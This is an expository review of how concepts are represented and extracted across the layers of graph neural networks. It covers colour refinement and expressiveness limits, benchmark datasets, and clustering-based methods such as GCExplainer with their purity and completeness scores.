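# Concept representations across the layers of graph neural networks

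## What happens in each layer of a graph neural network, and what counts as a concept?

A graph neural network (GNN) processes graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are documents and the edges are citations. Each layer of the network updates every node's vector, called its embedding, by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. The numbers in these embeddings have no evident meaning, so researchers who study concept representations try to translate them into properties that a person can recognise, such as "this node sits at the bottom of a house shape" or "this atom belongs to a carbon ring". Most of these studies examine only the last layer, but some examine every layer to find out how a node's concept changes with depth and whether simple patterns become parts of larger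 ones.

### From node features to embeddings

Each node starts with a feature vector $x_v$, which might encode the type of an atom or the words in a document. When a benchmark graph has no informative features, researchers give every node the same constant, so the network can use only the pattern of edges. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of task: node classification, where each node has a label, such as the topic of a document, and graph classification, where the whole graph has a single label, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

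Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models fit one general scheme, message passing:

$$m_v^{(l+1)} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_l\big(h_v^{(l)}, h_w^{(l)}, e_{vw}\big), \qquad h_v^{(l+1)} = U_l\big(h_v^{(l)}, m_v^{(l+1)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the embedding of node $v$ after $l$ layers, starting from $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. Each layer uses $M_l$ to compute a message from each neighbour, adds up the messages, and uses $U_l$ to combine the total with the node's own embedding. All nodes share the trained weights in $M_l$ and $U_l$, so two nodes with identical surroundings get identical embeddings wherever they are in the graph.

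The most prominent version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. For a single node its update reads

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W^{(l)} h_j^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $W^{(l)}$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The node counts as its own neighbour (a self-loop), and $d_i$ is its number of neighbours plus one for that loop. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ keeps nodes with many edges from swamping the rest.

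Many benchmarks contain a "house", a square with a triangular roof, which has one top node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes. Suppose the house is free-standing, every node has the feature 1, $W$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is left out. With self-loops, $d$ is 3 for the top and bottom nodes and 4 for the middle nodes. After one layer, the top node has the value $1/3 + 2/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.91$, the middle nodes have about 1.08 and the bottom nodes have about 0.96, so a single layer has separated the three roles. Xu and colleagues use a common simplification and write the GCN step as a plain mean over a node and its neighbours. A plain mean would leave every node in the house at exactly 1, so the exact weights matter when structure is the only signal.

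Two other architectures recur in the literature on concepts. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the GAT, which replaces the fixed weights with learned ones. It computes a score for each neighbour from the node's embedding and the neighbour's, then scales the scores around each node so that they add up to one. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues adds up the neighbours' embeddings without scaling them, adds the node's own embedding times $1+\epsilon$, and passes the total through a small multilayer network.

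These differences affect results on graphs without features. A weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so a GAT that starts from constant features cannot tell nodes apart. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) trained a GCN and a GAT on BA-Shapes, a benchmark of houses attached to a random graph, with an extra softmax after each layer for extracting concepts. The GCN reached 96.86 percent accuracy. The GAT reached 47.14 percent in all five runs, which is consistent with a network that gives every node the same answer, and Magister and Liò attribute the failure to the constant features. In a GIN with $\epsilon = 0$, the first sum on the free-standing house counts neighbours plus one. It gives 3 for both the top and the bottom, so those two roles separate only in the second layer. The layer at which a pattern becomes visible therefore depends partly on the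 architecture.

After one layer, a node's embedding depends on the node and its direct neighbours. After two layers it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, and after $k$ layers on nodes up to $k$ steps away, a region called the node's receptive field. In a six-node ring, information needs three layers to reach the opposite node; in a three-by-three grid, it needs four to travel between opposite corners. The networks that Magister and Liò trained had between two and seven layers. The receptive field limits what can influence an embedding, but a trained network may make little use of most of it.

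The GCN weights also depend on edges that lead out of the receptive field, because $d_j$ counts all the edges of neighbour $j$. In the house, the top node's value of 0.91 after one layer depends on the edges between the middle and bottom nodes, because those edges raise $d$ for the middle nodes. A drawing of a node's $k$-hop neighbourhood, the usual way to illustrate a concept at layer $k$, therefore leaves out a little of the information a GCN uses.

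Graph classification needs one vector for the whole graph, which pooling produces by taking the sum, mean or maximum over all node embeddings. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve how many nodes of each kind the graph contains, a mean only their proportions, and a maximum only which kinds occur. Most networks pool the last layer, but the GIN pools every layer and joins the results because, Xu and colleagues note, features from earlier layers sometimes generalise better.

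### What the last layer leaves out

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), the first widely used explanation method for these networks, explains one prediction at a time. It searches for a small subgraph and a few node features that, on their own, preserve as much information about the prediction as possible. The result shows which edges mattered, but not what the vectors in the intermediate layers represented.

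Concept methods go further by describing patterns that hold across many nodes, but they usually extract these patterns from the final layer's embeddings. Magister and Liò object that such explanations describe the outcome of message passing but not the process itself. Suppose the last layer of a four-layer network groups all the bottom nodes of houses together. The second layer may have already separated them, or it may have sorted nodes only by their number of neighbours, with the house pattern appearing in the fourth layer. The final grouping is the same in both cases, and if it contains an error, it doesn't show which layer introduced the error.

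Attention weights, which a GAT computes in every layer, don't solve this problem, because a weight gives only the share of a neighbour's vector that enters the sum and doesn't explain what the vector contains. Ying and colleagues add that an edge has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction one wants to explain, although the edge may be essential for one node and irrelevant for another. Magister and Liò use attention in their own design but say its value as explanation is debated.

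Reading concepts at every layer shows what each layer represents, but further evidence is needed to tell whether the network uses concepts in one layer to compute those in later layers. For example, suppose nodes with two neighbours form a group in layer 1, and many of the same nodes form a group of ring members in layer 3. The network may have used the first property to compute the second, or the two may merely coincide in the data.

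### From image concepts to graph concepts

The idea of reading concepts out of a network's internal vectors comes from image models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presented a method called TCAV. A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through a trained network, records the activations at some layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, TCAV computes the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's zebra score. Because a random set of pictures also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores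 differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has already thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that restriction with ACE, a method that cuts the images of a class into segments at three resolutions, runs each segment through the network and clusters the activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted concepts to be meaningful, coherent (examples resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts) and important for the prediction. Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six images, and they were right 99 percent of the time with ACE's clusters and 97 percent with hand-labelled concepts. The choice of layer was a compromise, because earlier layers were better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects. Researchers working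 on images thus already expected deeper layers to represent more complex concepts before anyone applied this idea to graphs.

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) adapted ACE to graphs in *GCExplainer*. They also drew on Yeh and colleagues, who had extracted concepts from image and text models with a topic model and proposed concept completeness, the accuracy with which a classifier can predict the task label from the concepts alone. ACE has to cut images up before it can cluster the pieces, but GCExplainer doesn't need this step because every node of a graph already has an embedding that summarises its surroundings. The resulting clusters are harder to recognise than a row of striped image patches, because someone has to draw the nodes' neighbourhoods and compare them.

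The word "concept" has since acquired four technical meanings in the graph literature:

- **A cluster of embeddings.** GCExplainer groups the last-layer embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treats each of the $k$ groups as a concept.
- **A discrete code.** Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, build the grouping into the network, which converts each embedding into a string of zeros and ones. Nodes with the same string share a concept, and a string of length $m$ allows up to $2^m$ of them.
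- **A direction in the embedding space.** Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, train a linear probe, a classifier of the form $w^\top h + b$, to predict a property such as "lies on a triangle", and take the direction of $w$ as the concept. For whole graphs they also use the average embedding of each class.
- **The activation pattern of one neuron**, meaning one coordinate of the embedding. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, mark the nodes at which the coordinate exceeds a threshold and search for the logical formula that best matches them, built from simple properties such as "is carbon" or "is next to oxygen". In a network trained on molecules, one neuron matched carbon rings and another the nitro group NO₂.

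The definition of a concept affects what one can say about how concepts change across layers. Clusters and codes put each node in exactly one group per layer, so each node has a single concept that can be followed from the first layer to the last. With directions and neurons, a node can have several concepts at once or none. The definitions also differ in how much the researcher must supply beforehand. A probe needs a named property with labels, and the neuron search can find only concepts that its list of basic properties can express. Clustering needs neither labels nor a list of properties, but k-means returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain $k$ patterns.

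The four definitions may disagree about the same network. A neuron is a direction that lies along a coordinate axis, and Pertl and colleagues stress that concepts need not line up with the axes. None of the definitions guarantees that a person will recognise the result. Xuanyuan and colleagues call a concept interpretable only if a practitioner could use an ordinary-language description of it to predict accurately which nodes in any graph belong to it. It seems safest to use "concept" for a property or pattern that many nodes share and a person can recognise, and to treat a cluster, code, direction or neuron as evidence for one.

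### The shared datasets

Most experiments in this field use the same few datasets. Ying and colleagues created several of the synthetic ones by attaching copies of a motif (a small recurring subgraph) to a larger base graph. The base is either a balanced binary tree or a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, a random graph in which a few nodes have very many edges.

| Dataset | Contents | Task | Known motif |
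|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | BA graph of 300 nodes, 80 five-node houses, 70 random edges | Node: top, middle or bottom of a house, or base | House |
| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs joined, with informative node features | Node: eight classes, for role and community | House |
| BA-Grid | BA graph with 80 three-by-three grids | Node: grid or base | Grid |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree with six-node rings | Node: ring or tree | Ring |
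| Tree-Grid | Binary tree with 80 three-by-three grids | Node: grid or tree | Grid |
| STARS | 1,500 random graphs with one to four stars attached | Graph: one, two, or three to four stars | Star |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | Graph: mutagenic or not | None planted; carbon rings and NO₂ are candidates |
| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 discussion threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges | Graph: question-and-answer or discussion | None planted; star-like shapes are a candidate |

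Descriptions of these datasets do not always match. Later papers credit Ying and colleagues with all five node-classification datasets, but Ying and colleagues list only four synthetic datasets and omit BA-Grid. They also say Tree-Cycles has 80 rings, but Magister and Liò report 871 nodes, which fits a tree of 511 nodes with 60 rings. The name MUTAG is more confusing, because Ying and colleagues use it for the 4,337 molecules that others call Mutagenicity, while the MUTAG of Xuanyuan and colleagues has seven atom types where Mutagenicity has 14 node features. Results reported under the names MUTAG and Mutagenicity are therefore not directly comparable.

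In the synthetic datasets, the designers know which subgraph determines the label, so a researcher can check whether an extracted concept matches it. The molecule and Reddit datasets have only plausible candidates for that subgraph. The evidence for NO₂ is good, since chemists independently know it as a sign of mutagenicity. The case for star shapes in Reddit-Binary depends on interpreting them as question-and-answer threads, where a few experts reply to many people.

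Even when a planted motif determines the label, the network may predict the label from something else. In Tree-Cycles, tree nodes have one or three neighbours and ring nodes have two, apart from the root and the points of attachment. A single layer can count neighbours, and that count is enough to classify most nodes correctly, so high accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence that any layer represents a ring.

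## What can a node's embedding encode after each layer?

A message-passing layer uses only a node's own vector and the vectors of its neighbours. This limits which nodes a network can tell apart after each layer, whatever weights it learns. Colour refinement, a 1968 algorithm also called the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, describes this limit. Mathematicians use it to check whether two graphs differ in structure.

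### Colour refinement

Each node starts with a colour that stands for its features, so nodes with identical features share a colour. In every round, all nodes change colour at once:

$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\Big)$$

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which repeats count. HASH assigns a different new colour to each distinct combination of a node's old colour and its neighbours' colours. The algorithm stops when a round does not increase the number of colours, which takes at most as many rounds as the graph has nodes.

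In the free-standing house with the same feature on every node, all five nodes start with the same colour. Round 1 can separate nodes only by their number of neighbours, so it distinguishes the middle nodes, which have three, from the top and bottom nodes, which have two. Round 2 separates the top node, which has two middle neighbours, from the bottom nodes, which each have one middle neighbour and one bottom neighbour. Round 3 changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

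| Role | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Value after one GCN layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | a | b (two neighbours) | d (neighbours c, c) | 1/3 + 2/√12 ≈ 0.911 |
| Middle | a | c (three neighbours) | e (neighbours b, b, c) | 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/√12 ≈ 1.077 |
| Bottom | a | b (two neighbours) | f (neighbours b, c) | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/√12 ≈ 0.955 |

One colouring refines another if any two nodes that share a colour in the first also share a colour in the second. Each round's colouring refines the previous one, because HASH takes the old colour as an input and never gives two different inputs the same result. Nodes that share a colour may therefore get different colours in a later round, but once their colours differ, they never share one again.

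### The limit on message passing

Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved that two nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds have the same embedding after $t$ layers, for every choice of weights. Xu and colleagues independently proved the corresponding result for whole graphs.

The proof goes layer by layer. Assume that the claim holds up to layer $t-1$, and take two nodes with the same colour in round $t$. They had the same colour in round $t-1$, and one can pair their neighbours so that the two in each pair also shared a colour in that round. By assumption, the two nodes had equal embeddings after layer $t-1$, and so did the neighbours in each pair. Paired neighbours therefore send equal messages, the totals are equal, and the update returns the same vector for both nodes.

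Clusters, codes, probes and neurons all take the embedding as their only input, so they cannot separate nodes with the same embedding. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate square. Every node has two neighbours, so without informative features all seven nodes keep the same colour through every round of colour refinement. No method could therefore extract the concept "lies on a triangle" from a message-passing network on this graph.

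A classifier may still seem to detect such a property when something else in the data correlates with it. Purgał (2020), in *Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, trained several networks to recognise whether a random graph contains four nodes that are all connected to one another, a pattern that message passing cannot detect in general. A GCN was right on 91 percent of new graphs with 16 nodes, the size used in training, but on only 51 percent of graphs with 32 nodes. Another GCN identified graphs containing a cycle with 99.96 percent accuracy but scored 24 percent on a test set of simple lines and rings. Purgał concludes that the networks had learned some other property. The same could happen with a probe for triangles, so its accuracy on graphs like those used in training cannot establish that the embedding encodes triangles.

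Networks can reach this limit. Morris and colleagues proved that for any given graph there are weights with which a simple network reproduces the colours exactly, layer by layer. Xu and colleagues showed that to do this, each layer must give different results for different combinations of a node's vector and its neighbours' vectors. Sums can meet this condition if a suitable function transforms the vectors first, which is why the GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors and uses a multilayer network. Taking means fails the condition because it preserves only the proportions of different neighbours. When Xu and colleagues gave every node in Reddit-Binary the same feature, the GIN reached 92.4 percent accuracy, while the networks that took means reached 50.0 percent, no better than guessing.

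### Unfolding trees and logical formulas

A node's colour after $k$ rounds corresponds to its unfolding tree of height $k$. The node is the root, its neighbours are the children, their neighbours are the grandchildren, and so on. Each node's neighbours include its parent in the tree, so the same node can appear many times. Two nodes have the same colour after $k$ rounds exactly when their trees of height $k$ match, including the node features.

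In the house, the trees of height 1 for the top and bottom nodes both have a root with two children. At height 2, the top node's children have three children each, while a bottom node has one child with three children and one with two. In the triangle and the square, every node of every tree has two children, however far the tree extends. The tree does not record whether two branches reach the same node or two similar ones, so it cannot show that a ring closes.

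This matters when researchers draw subgraphs to illustrate concepts. A drawing of the house's top node, its direct neighbours and all the edges among them is a triangle. The same drawing for a bottom node is a path of three nodes. But a GIN gives both nodes the same embedding after one layer, because the edge between the two middle nodes does not affect the top node's embedding until layer 2. A drawing can therefore show a pattern that the layer cannot encode, and someone who looked only at top nodes might name the concept "triangle".

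Logic offers a way to write down what each layer can encode. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, matched message passing with graded modal logic, a language for properties of nodes. Its formulas start from node features and combine them with "not", "and" and statements of the form "at least $k$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$", which *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) writes as $\Diamond^{\geq k}\varphi$. The depth of a formula is the number of such statements nested inside one another. With $\top$ for a condition that every node meets, the roles in the free-standing house have these formulas:

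$$\text{middle: } \Diamond^{\geq 3}\top \qquad\qquad \text{top: } \neg\Diamond^{\geq 3}\top \,\wedge\, \Diamond^{\geq 2}\,\Diamond^{\geq 3}\top$$

A formula of depth 1 describes a middle node as having at least three neighbours. A formula of depth 2 describes the top node as having fewer than three neighbours, at least two of which have three or more neighbours themselves. These depths match the rounds in which colour refinement separates the roles. However, the formula for the top node identifies it only within the house, because a node elsewhere can meet the same conditions without belonging to any house.

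Barceló and colleagues proved that a network can compute every classifier in this logic, with as many layers as the formula is deep. Their construction reserves one coordinate of the embedding for each part of the formula. The coordinate for "has at least three neighbours" becomes correct in layer 1, and layer 2 uses it to compute "has at least two neighbours with at least three neighbours". The proof shows that message passing can support the kind of hierarchy researchers hope to find when they compare concepts across layers.

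A network does not have to work this way. In another proof, for networks that combine information from the whole graph in a final step, Barceló and colleagues build a network that packs each node's entire neighbourhood into a single number and evaluates the formula only at the end, by decoding these numbers. Its intermediate layers compute no parts of the formula. A network that predicts correctly therefore may or may not have built a hierarchy of concepts step by step.

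The match with graded modal logic holds among properties expressible in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "there is" and "for all". Networks can also express some properties that first-order logic cannot. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours of one type as of another. The match becomes exact for networks that count identical neighbours only up to a fixed limit, according to *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025).

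With message passing alone, a node's embedding still cannot encode properties of distant parts of the graph. Barceló and colleagues trained networks to find red nodes in graphs that also contain a blue node somewhere. On line-shaped graphs, a seven-layer message-passing network reached 89 percent accuracy, although answering "no" everywhere would give about 80 percent. A single layer reached 100 percent when it could also read a summary of all nodes, called a readout. Readouts therefore change what an embedding at a given depth can encode. Barceló and colleagues asked whether networks with readouts can express exactly the properties definable in C², a logic with two variables and counting. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that these networks can express more.

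### Why a GCN can be one layer ahead

Colour refinement needs two rounds to separate the three roles in the house, but a GCN needs only one layer (last column of the table) because its weights already depend on how many edges each neighbour has.

Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020) showed in *Let's Agree to Degree* that, in general, a GCN can be one round ahead of colour refinement, but no more. After $t$ layers, it can separate nodes that colour refinement separates only in round $t+1$, because it has each node's number of neighbours from the start, while colour refinement needs one round to compute it. This advantage disappears if the layer takes a plain mean over the node and its neighbours, because the only neighbour count the mean uses is the node's own, which any layer can compute by counting incoming messages.

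This difference may explain why two results on Reddit-Binary appear to conflict. Xu and colleagues treated the GCN as a network that takes means and reported 50.0 percent, while Magister and Liò used the original weights and reported 72.95 percent. The experiments also differed in training and other details, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A GCN has access to more information than a GIN at the same depth, so separating the tops and bottoms of houses one layer earlier doesn't necessarily mean that the GCN learned the concept faster.

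A GCN can also lose distinctions that colour refinement keeps. In a graph of one carbon atom joined to one oxygen atom, with self-loops, $d$ is 2 for both atoms. Each atom's new vector is therefore half the carbon vector plus half the oxygen vector, multiplied by the same weight matrix, so the layer gives the two atoms identical embeddings even though their input features differed. Geerts and colleagues proved that the standard GCN cannot reproduce colour refinement in general, and that adding one adjustable number, which weights the node's own vector against those of its neighbours, removes the problem. Kipf and Welling had already suggested this change when they introduced the GCN.

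### Attention over identical features

A GAT that starts from identical features cannot match even the first round of colour refinement, because its weighted averages are the same for every node. Extra layers don't help, because all nodes leave the first layer with the same vector and the same thing happens in every later layer. Purgał tested this by having networks recognise graphs in which some node has at least seven neighbours. On graphs of the training size, a GCN reached 100 percent and basic graph attention 59 percent. Attaching random numbers to the nodes to make them distinguishable raised the attention network to 99 percent.

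The argument accounts for the GAT's score of 47.14 percent on BA-Shapes in Magister and Liò's experiments. Base nodes make up 300 of the 700 nodes, or 42.9 percent, so a network that always predicts "base" should score near that figure, depending on which nodes are in the test set. For example, it would score 47.14 percent if 66 of 140 test nodes were base nodes. Concept completeness was also 47.14 percent in every run, as expected if all nodes belonged to the same concept.

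Results on their other datasets suggest that the features are the cause. On the Grid dataset, where the task is to detect whether a random graph contains a three-by-three grid, the GAT scored 50.00 percent in every run, and on STARS, which has three classes, it scored 33.33 percent. Both datasets have constant features. On House-Colour, where the label depends on coloured houses and the input includes their colours, the GAT reached 98.2 percent and the GCN 98.5 percent.

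On STARS, the GAT's concept completeness was 54.67 percent, well above its accuracy of 33.33 percent. For whole graphs, Magister and Liò compute completeness from how often each concept occurs in the graph. If every node has the same concept, this count is the number of nodes, and graphs with more stars attached tend to be larger. The score probably reflects graph size and is not evidence that the GAT learned anything about stars.

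Informative features reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard attention, like a mean, captures the distribution of a node's neighbours but not the exact neighbourhood. Standard attention therefore cannot distinguish two neighbourhoods with the same kinds of node in the same proportions but in different numbers.

### What training keeps

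These results concern what a layer can encode, but a trained network may keep much less, because nothing forces it to give different colours different embeddings. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains that colour refinement never merges different inputs, whereas a network's layers may do so. Some merging follows from the architecture. Suppose a layer multiplies each neighbour's value by a weight, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the results. Five neighbours with the value 1 give the same total as two neighbours with the values 2 and 3, whatever the weight. Training can cause further merging, since it doesn't reward distinctions that don't help with the task.

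Forming useful concepts requires merging some colours. Suppose a single edge joins one middle node of a house in BA-Shapes to the base graph, and ignore the extra random edges. The attached middle node now has four neighbours, which breaks the symmetry, and by round 2 all five nodes of the house have different colours. The attached node's colour also starts to depend on the base node's number of neighbours in round 2. This information reaches three more nodes of the house in round 3 and the bottom node on the far side in round 4. After four rounds, two houses attached to base nodes with different numbers of neighbours have no colour in common. Magister and Liò used four layers on this dataset, so a network that groups all bottom nodes into one concept has to discard many differences that it could encode.

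Ignoring such differences can improve or reduce accuracy, as experiments by Xu and colleagues show. They compared their networks with the WL subtree kernel, which classifies graphs by counting the colours from every round. None of the networks fitted the training data better than the kernel. On unseen graphs from Reddit-Binary, however, the GIN reached 92.4 percent accuracy and the kernel 81.0 percent. The kernel treats any two different colours as unrelated, while a network can learn similar embeddings for similar neighbourhoods. On NCI1, a dataset of molecules, the kernel was more accurate, with 86.0 percent to the GIN's 82.7 percent.

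Magister and Liò provide an example of merging inside a trained network. In their purely concept-based design, the three neighbours of a bottom node of a house in BA-Shapes all had the same concept code, although two belonged to the same house as the bottom node and one was a base node. Magister and Liò regard the code as correct for the two house nodes and wrong for the base node. But the two house nodes are a middle node and another bottom node, which usually have different numbers of neighbours, so colour refinement would normally separate even these two in round 1. Whether the code is too coarse depends on which concept one expects the layer to represent.

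Training can also fail to find a solution that the architecture allows. Barceló and colleagues tested networks with readouts on a property built from three nested counting statements about nodes that are not neighbours, which such networks can in theory compute exactly. With three layers, the networks reached 82 percent accuracy on the training graphs and 80 percent on new graphs of the same size. Adding more layers did not significantly improve the results.

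Clustering can also merge groups of nodes. After one GCN layer, the nodes of the house have three distinct values: 0.911, 0.955 and 1.077. With $k = 2$, k-means puts the top and bottom nodes together because their values are closest, which happens to reproduce the colours of round 1. With $k = 3$, it recovers all three roles from the same network. A concept that seems to be missing from a layer may therefore be encoded in the embeddings but not separated by the clustering.

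The guarantee that groups only split therefore applies to colours, not to trained embeddings or the clusters made from them. A layer may merge nodes that the previous layer separated. Oversmoothing, the tendency of embeddings to become alike as layers are added, is an extreme case. A later layer can also restore a lost distinction. If one GCN layer mapped every node of the house to the same nonzero vector, the next could separate the three roles again, because each layer uses the graph's edges again. A concept found in layers 1 and 3 but not in layer 2 therefore need not have been hidden in layer 2. Researchers have to measure whether the clusters in a real network refine one another.

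The usefulness of colour refinement also depends on the data. On benchmarks where every node has the same features, it gives the earliest layer at which each structural distinction can appear. In a citation network where almost every document has its own combination of words, nearly all nodes have different colours before the first layer. Colour refinement then rules out almost nothing, and which concepts appear depends mainly on what information the network learns to keep.

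## How are concepts extracted from a trained network?

Colour refinement shows which distinctions a network could make. To find out which ones a trained network does make, researchers pass the data through it, record the embeddings at some layer and search them for patterns. Some methods look for groups of nodes with similar embeddings, while others look for a coordinate or direction that matches a recognisable property.

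### Clustering the nodes

GCExplainer, the clustering method that Magister and colleagues introduced in 2021, has five steps:

1. Pass the whole dataset through the network and record each node's embedding after the last message-passing layer.
2. Run k-means on these vectors to divide the nodes into $k$ clusters.
3. For each cluster, take the few nodes nearest its centre and draw each one with all its neighbours up to $n$ steps away.
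4. Inspect the drawings. If one cluster contains several patterns, or several clusters show the same pattern, change $k$ or $n$ and repeat.
5. To explain a prediction for a node, find the cluster centre nearest to its embedding. For a whole graph, collect the clusters of all its nodes.

K-means starts with $k$ centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its vectors and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the embeddings $h_v$ and the centres $\mu_c$ of their clusters $C_c$, or leaves it unchanged:

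$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \sum_{v \in C_c} \lVert h_v - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

Magister and colleagues used $k = 10$ for most of the synthetic datasets, because larger values mostly produced duplicates, and $k = 30$ for BA-Community, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. They chose $n$ to fit the expected pattern. For example, on BA-Shapes, two steps from any node of a house are enough to show the whole house.

One cluster for BA-Shapes contained bottom nodes of houses, and another contained top nodes, drawn with the edge that attaches the house to the base graph. Two others differed in whether that edge was on the same side of the house as the clustered node or on the far side. The network kept this distinction even though the labels, which are only top, middle, bottom and base, don't depend on it.

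### Purity and completeness

Magister and colleagues score the clusters in two ways. One is concept purity, which measures how alike the drawings within a cluster are, using graph edit distance. This distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. For example, a house and a house with one base node attached are two edits apart, a node and an edge. A purity of 0 means the drawings are identical, and higher values are worse. Because graph edit distance takes a lot of computation, they average it over only the three examples nearest the cluster's centre and skip drawings with more than 15 nodes.

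Purity compares drawings, which can differ even when the embeddings are equal. For example, the one-step drawing of a house's top node is a triangle, while that of a bottom node is a path. These drawings are one edit apart, so a cluster containing both nodes would get a worse purity score, although the nodes have the same embedding after one GIN layer.

To measure concept completeness, the accuracy of predictions from the concepts alone, Magister and colleagues train a decision tree on the clusters and true labels of the training nodes and test it on the remaining nodes. If the tree receives only the number of a node's cluster, it has to give every node in that cluster the same answer. Let $n_{c,y}$ be the number of test nodes in cluster $c$ with label $y$. A classifier that answers $f(c)$ for cluster $c$ is right on $n_{c,f(c)}$ of them, so the best possible choice is the most common label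 in each cluster:

$$\text{completeness} \le \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \max_{y}\, n_{c,y}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test nodes. For simplicity, this example uses all 700 nodes of BA-Shapes, which consist of 300 base, 80 top, 160 middle and 160 bottom nodes. With a single cluster, completeness is at most 300/700, or 0.429. With two clusters that separate houses from the base graph, the limit is (300 + 160)/700, or 0.657. If the clusters also separate middle nodes from the rest of the house, the limit rises to (300 + 160 + 160)/700, or 0.886. Splitting a cluster can never lower this limit, so methods that produce many clusters have an advantage.

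The formula doesn't apply to whole graphs when the classifier receives the counts of several concepts at once. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023) used such counts to classify images of breast tissue, represented as graphs with cells as nodes. Completeness rose from 72.8 percent with 4 concepts to 82.1 percent with 256, then fell to 74.5 percent with 512. The clusters became less distinct as their number grew. The smaller differences in completeness mean little, because the test set had only 78 graphs and a single graph changes the score by more than a percentage point.

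### Final-layer results

Magister and colleagues reported these scores for clusters from the last message-passing layer:

| Dataset | Completeness | Accuracy of the network | Average purity (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.100 |
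| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |

Their training details give an accuracy of 95.2 percent for BA-Community and 99.0 percent for BA-Grid, so the table probably has these two values swapped.

On four of the seven datasets, the concepts predict the labels better than the network does. This is possible because the decision tree learns from the true labels rather than the network's predictions. High completeness therefore shows that the clusters carry information about the label, but the network may compute its answer from something else.

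The low score on BA-Community, where the labels combine a node's role with its community, is more informative. Clusters could reach 0.657 by identifying the community and separating houses from the base graph, without distinguishing any roles within a house. The reported score of 0.678 is barely higher, which suggests that the clusters captured little about these roles. In the drawings, one cluster also mixed top and bottom nodes.

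The embeddings contain the information needed to distinguish the roles, because the network's final linear layer uses them to classify at least 95 percent of nodes correctly. K-means nevertheless failed to separate the roles. Magister and colleagues attribute the low score to the 600 base nodes, which dominate the clusters. K-means also treats all directions in the embedding space alike, so it can divide the base nodes by large differences among them without separating nodes by a smaller difference that determines the label. On Mutagenicity, where completeness is also well below accuracy, Magister and colleagues suggest increasing $k$.

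### Grouping by role or by house

Magister and colleagues tried two other clustering algorithms. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every node in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. DBSCAN joins points that lie close together in dense regions and treats isolated points as noise. To compare the algorithms, they listed eight concepts they expected to find in BA-Shapes, such as "bottom node, with the attaching edge on the far side". K-means recovered up to five of the eight from the unprocessed embeddings. The other two algorithms recovered none in any layer, because they grouped nodes from the same house together.

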